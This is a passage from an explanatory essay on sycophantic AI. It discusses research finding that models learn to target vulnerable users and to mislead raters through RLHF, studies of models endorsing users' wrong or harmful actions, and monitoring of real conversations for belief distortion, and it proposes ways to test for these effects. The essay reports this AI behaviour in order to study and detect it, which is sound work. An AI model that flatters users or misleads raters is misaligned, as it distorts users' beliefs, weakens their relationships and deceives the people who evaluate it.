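They reply that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate for most people. If even a small share of real users reward harmful answers, the 2% result suggests that a model can learn to find and target them. They also argue that repeatedly training such a model and releasing it to real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study with real people that Wen and colleagues published the same year, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead paid raters about factual and programming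 questions. Misleading paid raters should be harder than misleading users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer.

The reply is convincing about what training can do, but not about how often this happens. In the simulation, the vulnerable 2% of users gave consistent feedback, and every conversation received a score. Real feedback is much sparser. At Meta, about 1,000 messages in a million received a heart, so if 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted as often as anyone else, they would supply about 20 of those hearts, which may be too few for a model to learn from. But people who depend on a chatbot probably use it more and react to it more often, and a large company collects feedback on far more than a million messages.

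### Flattery that works on almost everyone

Testing by type of user won't reveal a fault that affects all types equally. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and others from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

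The researchers used three sets of questions:

- On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a side, and the models did so 48% more.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.
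- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature or lying about having sent a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a side.

The paper's main result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure seems to mean percentage points, since 48, 51 and 47 average about 49.

Most answers to the first and third sets didn't clearly take a side, and the researchers left those out of the rates. For the typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts were included, so it openly endorsed roughly 10% of the acts in the whole set, which is still far too many. The researchers also found that users often take a neutral answer as approval, so the 10% figure may understate how often users would think the model approved.

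A developer can easily run a test like this on every new version, and OpenAI would have had a score to look at before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. However, if every poster in the set is in the wrong, a model that condemns everybody would get a perfect score. The developer could fix this by adding an equal number of posts where the poster was right, then taking the share of right posters the model sides with and subtracting the share of wrong posters it sides with. A model that always sides with the poster and one that never does would both score 0.

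### What flattering advice did to 2,405 people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In two of them, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either approve or disapprove of their actions. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

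People who talked to the flattering chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

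Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering adviser more, and in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they were 13% more willing to use it again. The more harmful version would therefore have won an A/B test that measured ratings or return visits, as happened in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the answer significantly changed how they judged the dispute. The effects of flattery remained after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI. They were stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective, and many described the flattering adviser as objective or fair. A label warning that the advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to help much.

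These experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery making people surer of themselves from the effect of criticism making them less sure. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was in the right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers measured their intentions soon after the advice, not what they later did.

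The design is still a good model for testing an adviser. The shop could randomly assign customers to two versions of the adviser and, before they pay, ask them what resolution their chosen set has. If a customer gives five stars but wrongly answers "8K", the shop has found a problem that the rating alone would not show. The test adds only one question and doesn't require waiting for delivery, but it can detect only misunderstandings that the designer has thought to ask about.

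### Monitoring real conversations

Tests before release use prepared questions or recruited users. The best evidence about ordinary use is the rest of Anthropic's analysis in *Who's in Charge?*. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one point of a person's on a four-point scale, which is a fairly loose standard.

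About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A company that tests its assistant mainly on programming would see few such conversations.

The distortion mostly came from the assistant confirming what users already believed, and the assistant rarely made things up. An automatic fact-checker would miss much of this distortion because many of the beliefs are about another person's motives or feelings, which can't be checked against a product sheet.

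The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote and regretted it at once. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of those beliefs.

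This difference also appeared in user ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with signs of distorted actions had a lower share of thumbs up than average, while those in which the user had adopted a false belief had a higher share. People can complain about advice they regret, but someone who still believes what the assistant confirmed has no reason to. A company that searches for harm among its thumbs down will therefore find the distorted actions but overlook the false beliefs.

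Users who were vulnerable, strongly attached to the assistant or dependent on it had higher rates of both potential and actual harm. This fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, but it doesn't show that Claude treats these users differently. They may bring it more difficult questions. Asking Claude the same question with two different user profiles would help separate these explanations.

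Monitoring also can't easily show whether a new version made things worse. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the users, their topics and the people who chose to give ratings may all have changed too. To find out whether the new models caused the rise, the company would have had to assign users to the old and new versions at random.

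The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision a week later and never mentioned it to Claude. They therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. A shop can do better, because it knows who bought each television and can ask the buyers about it.
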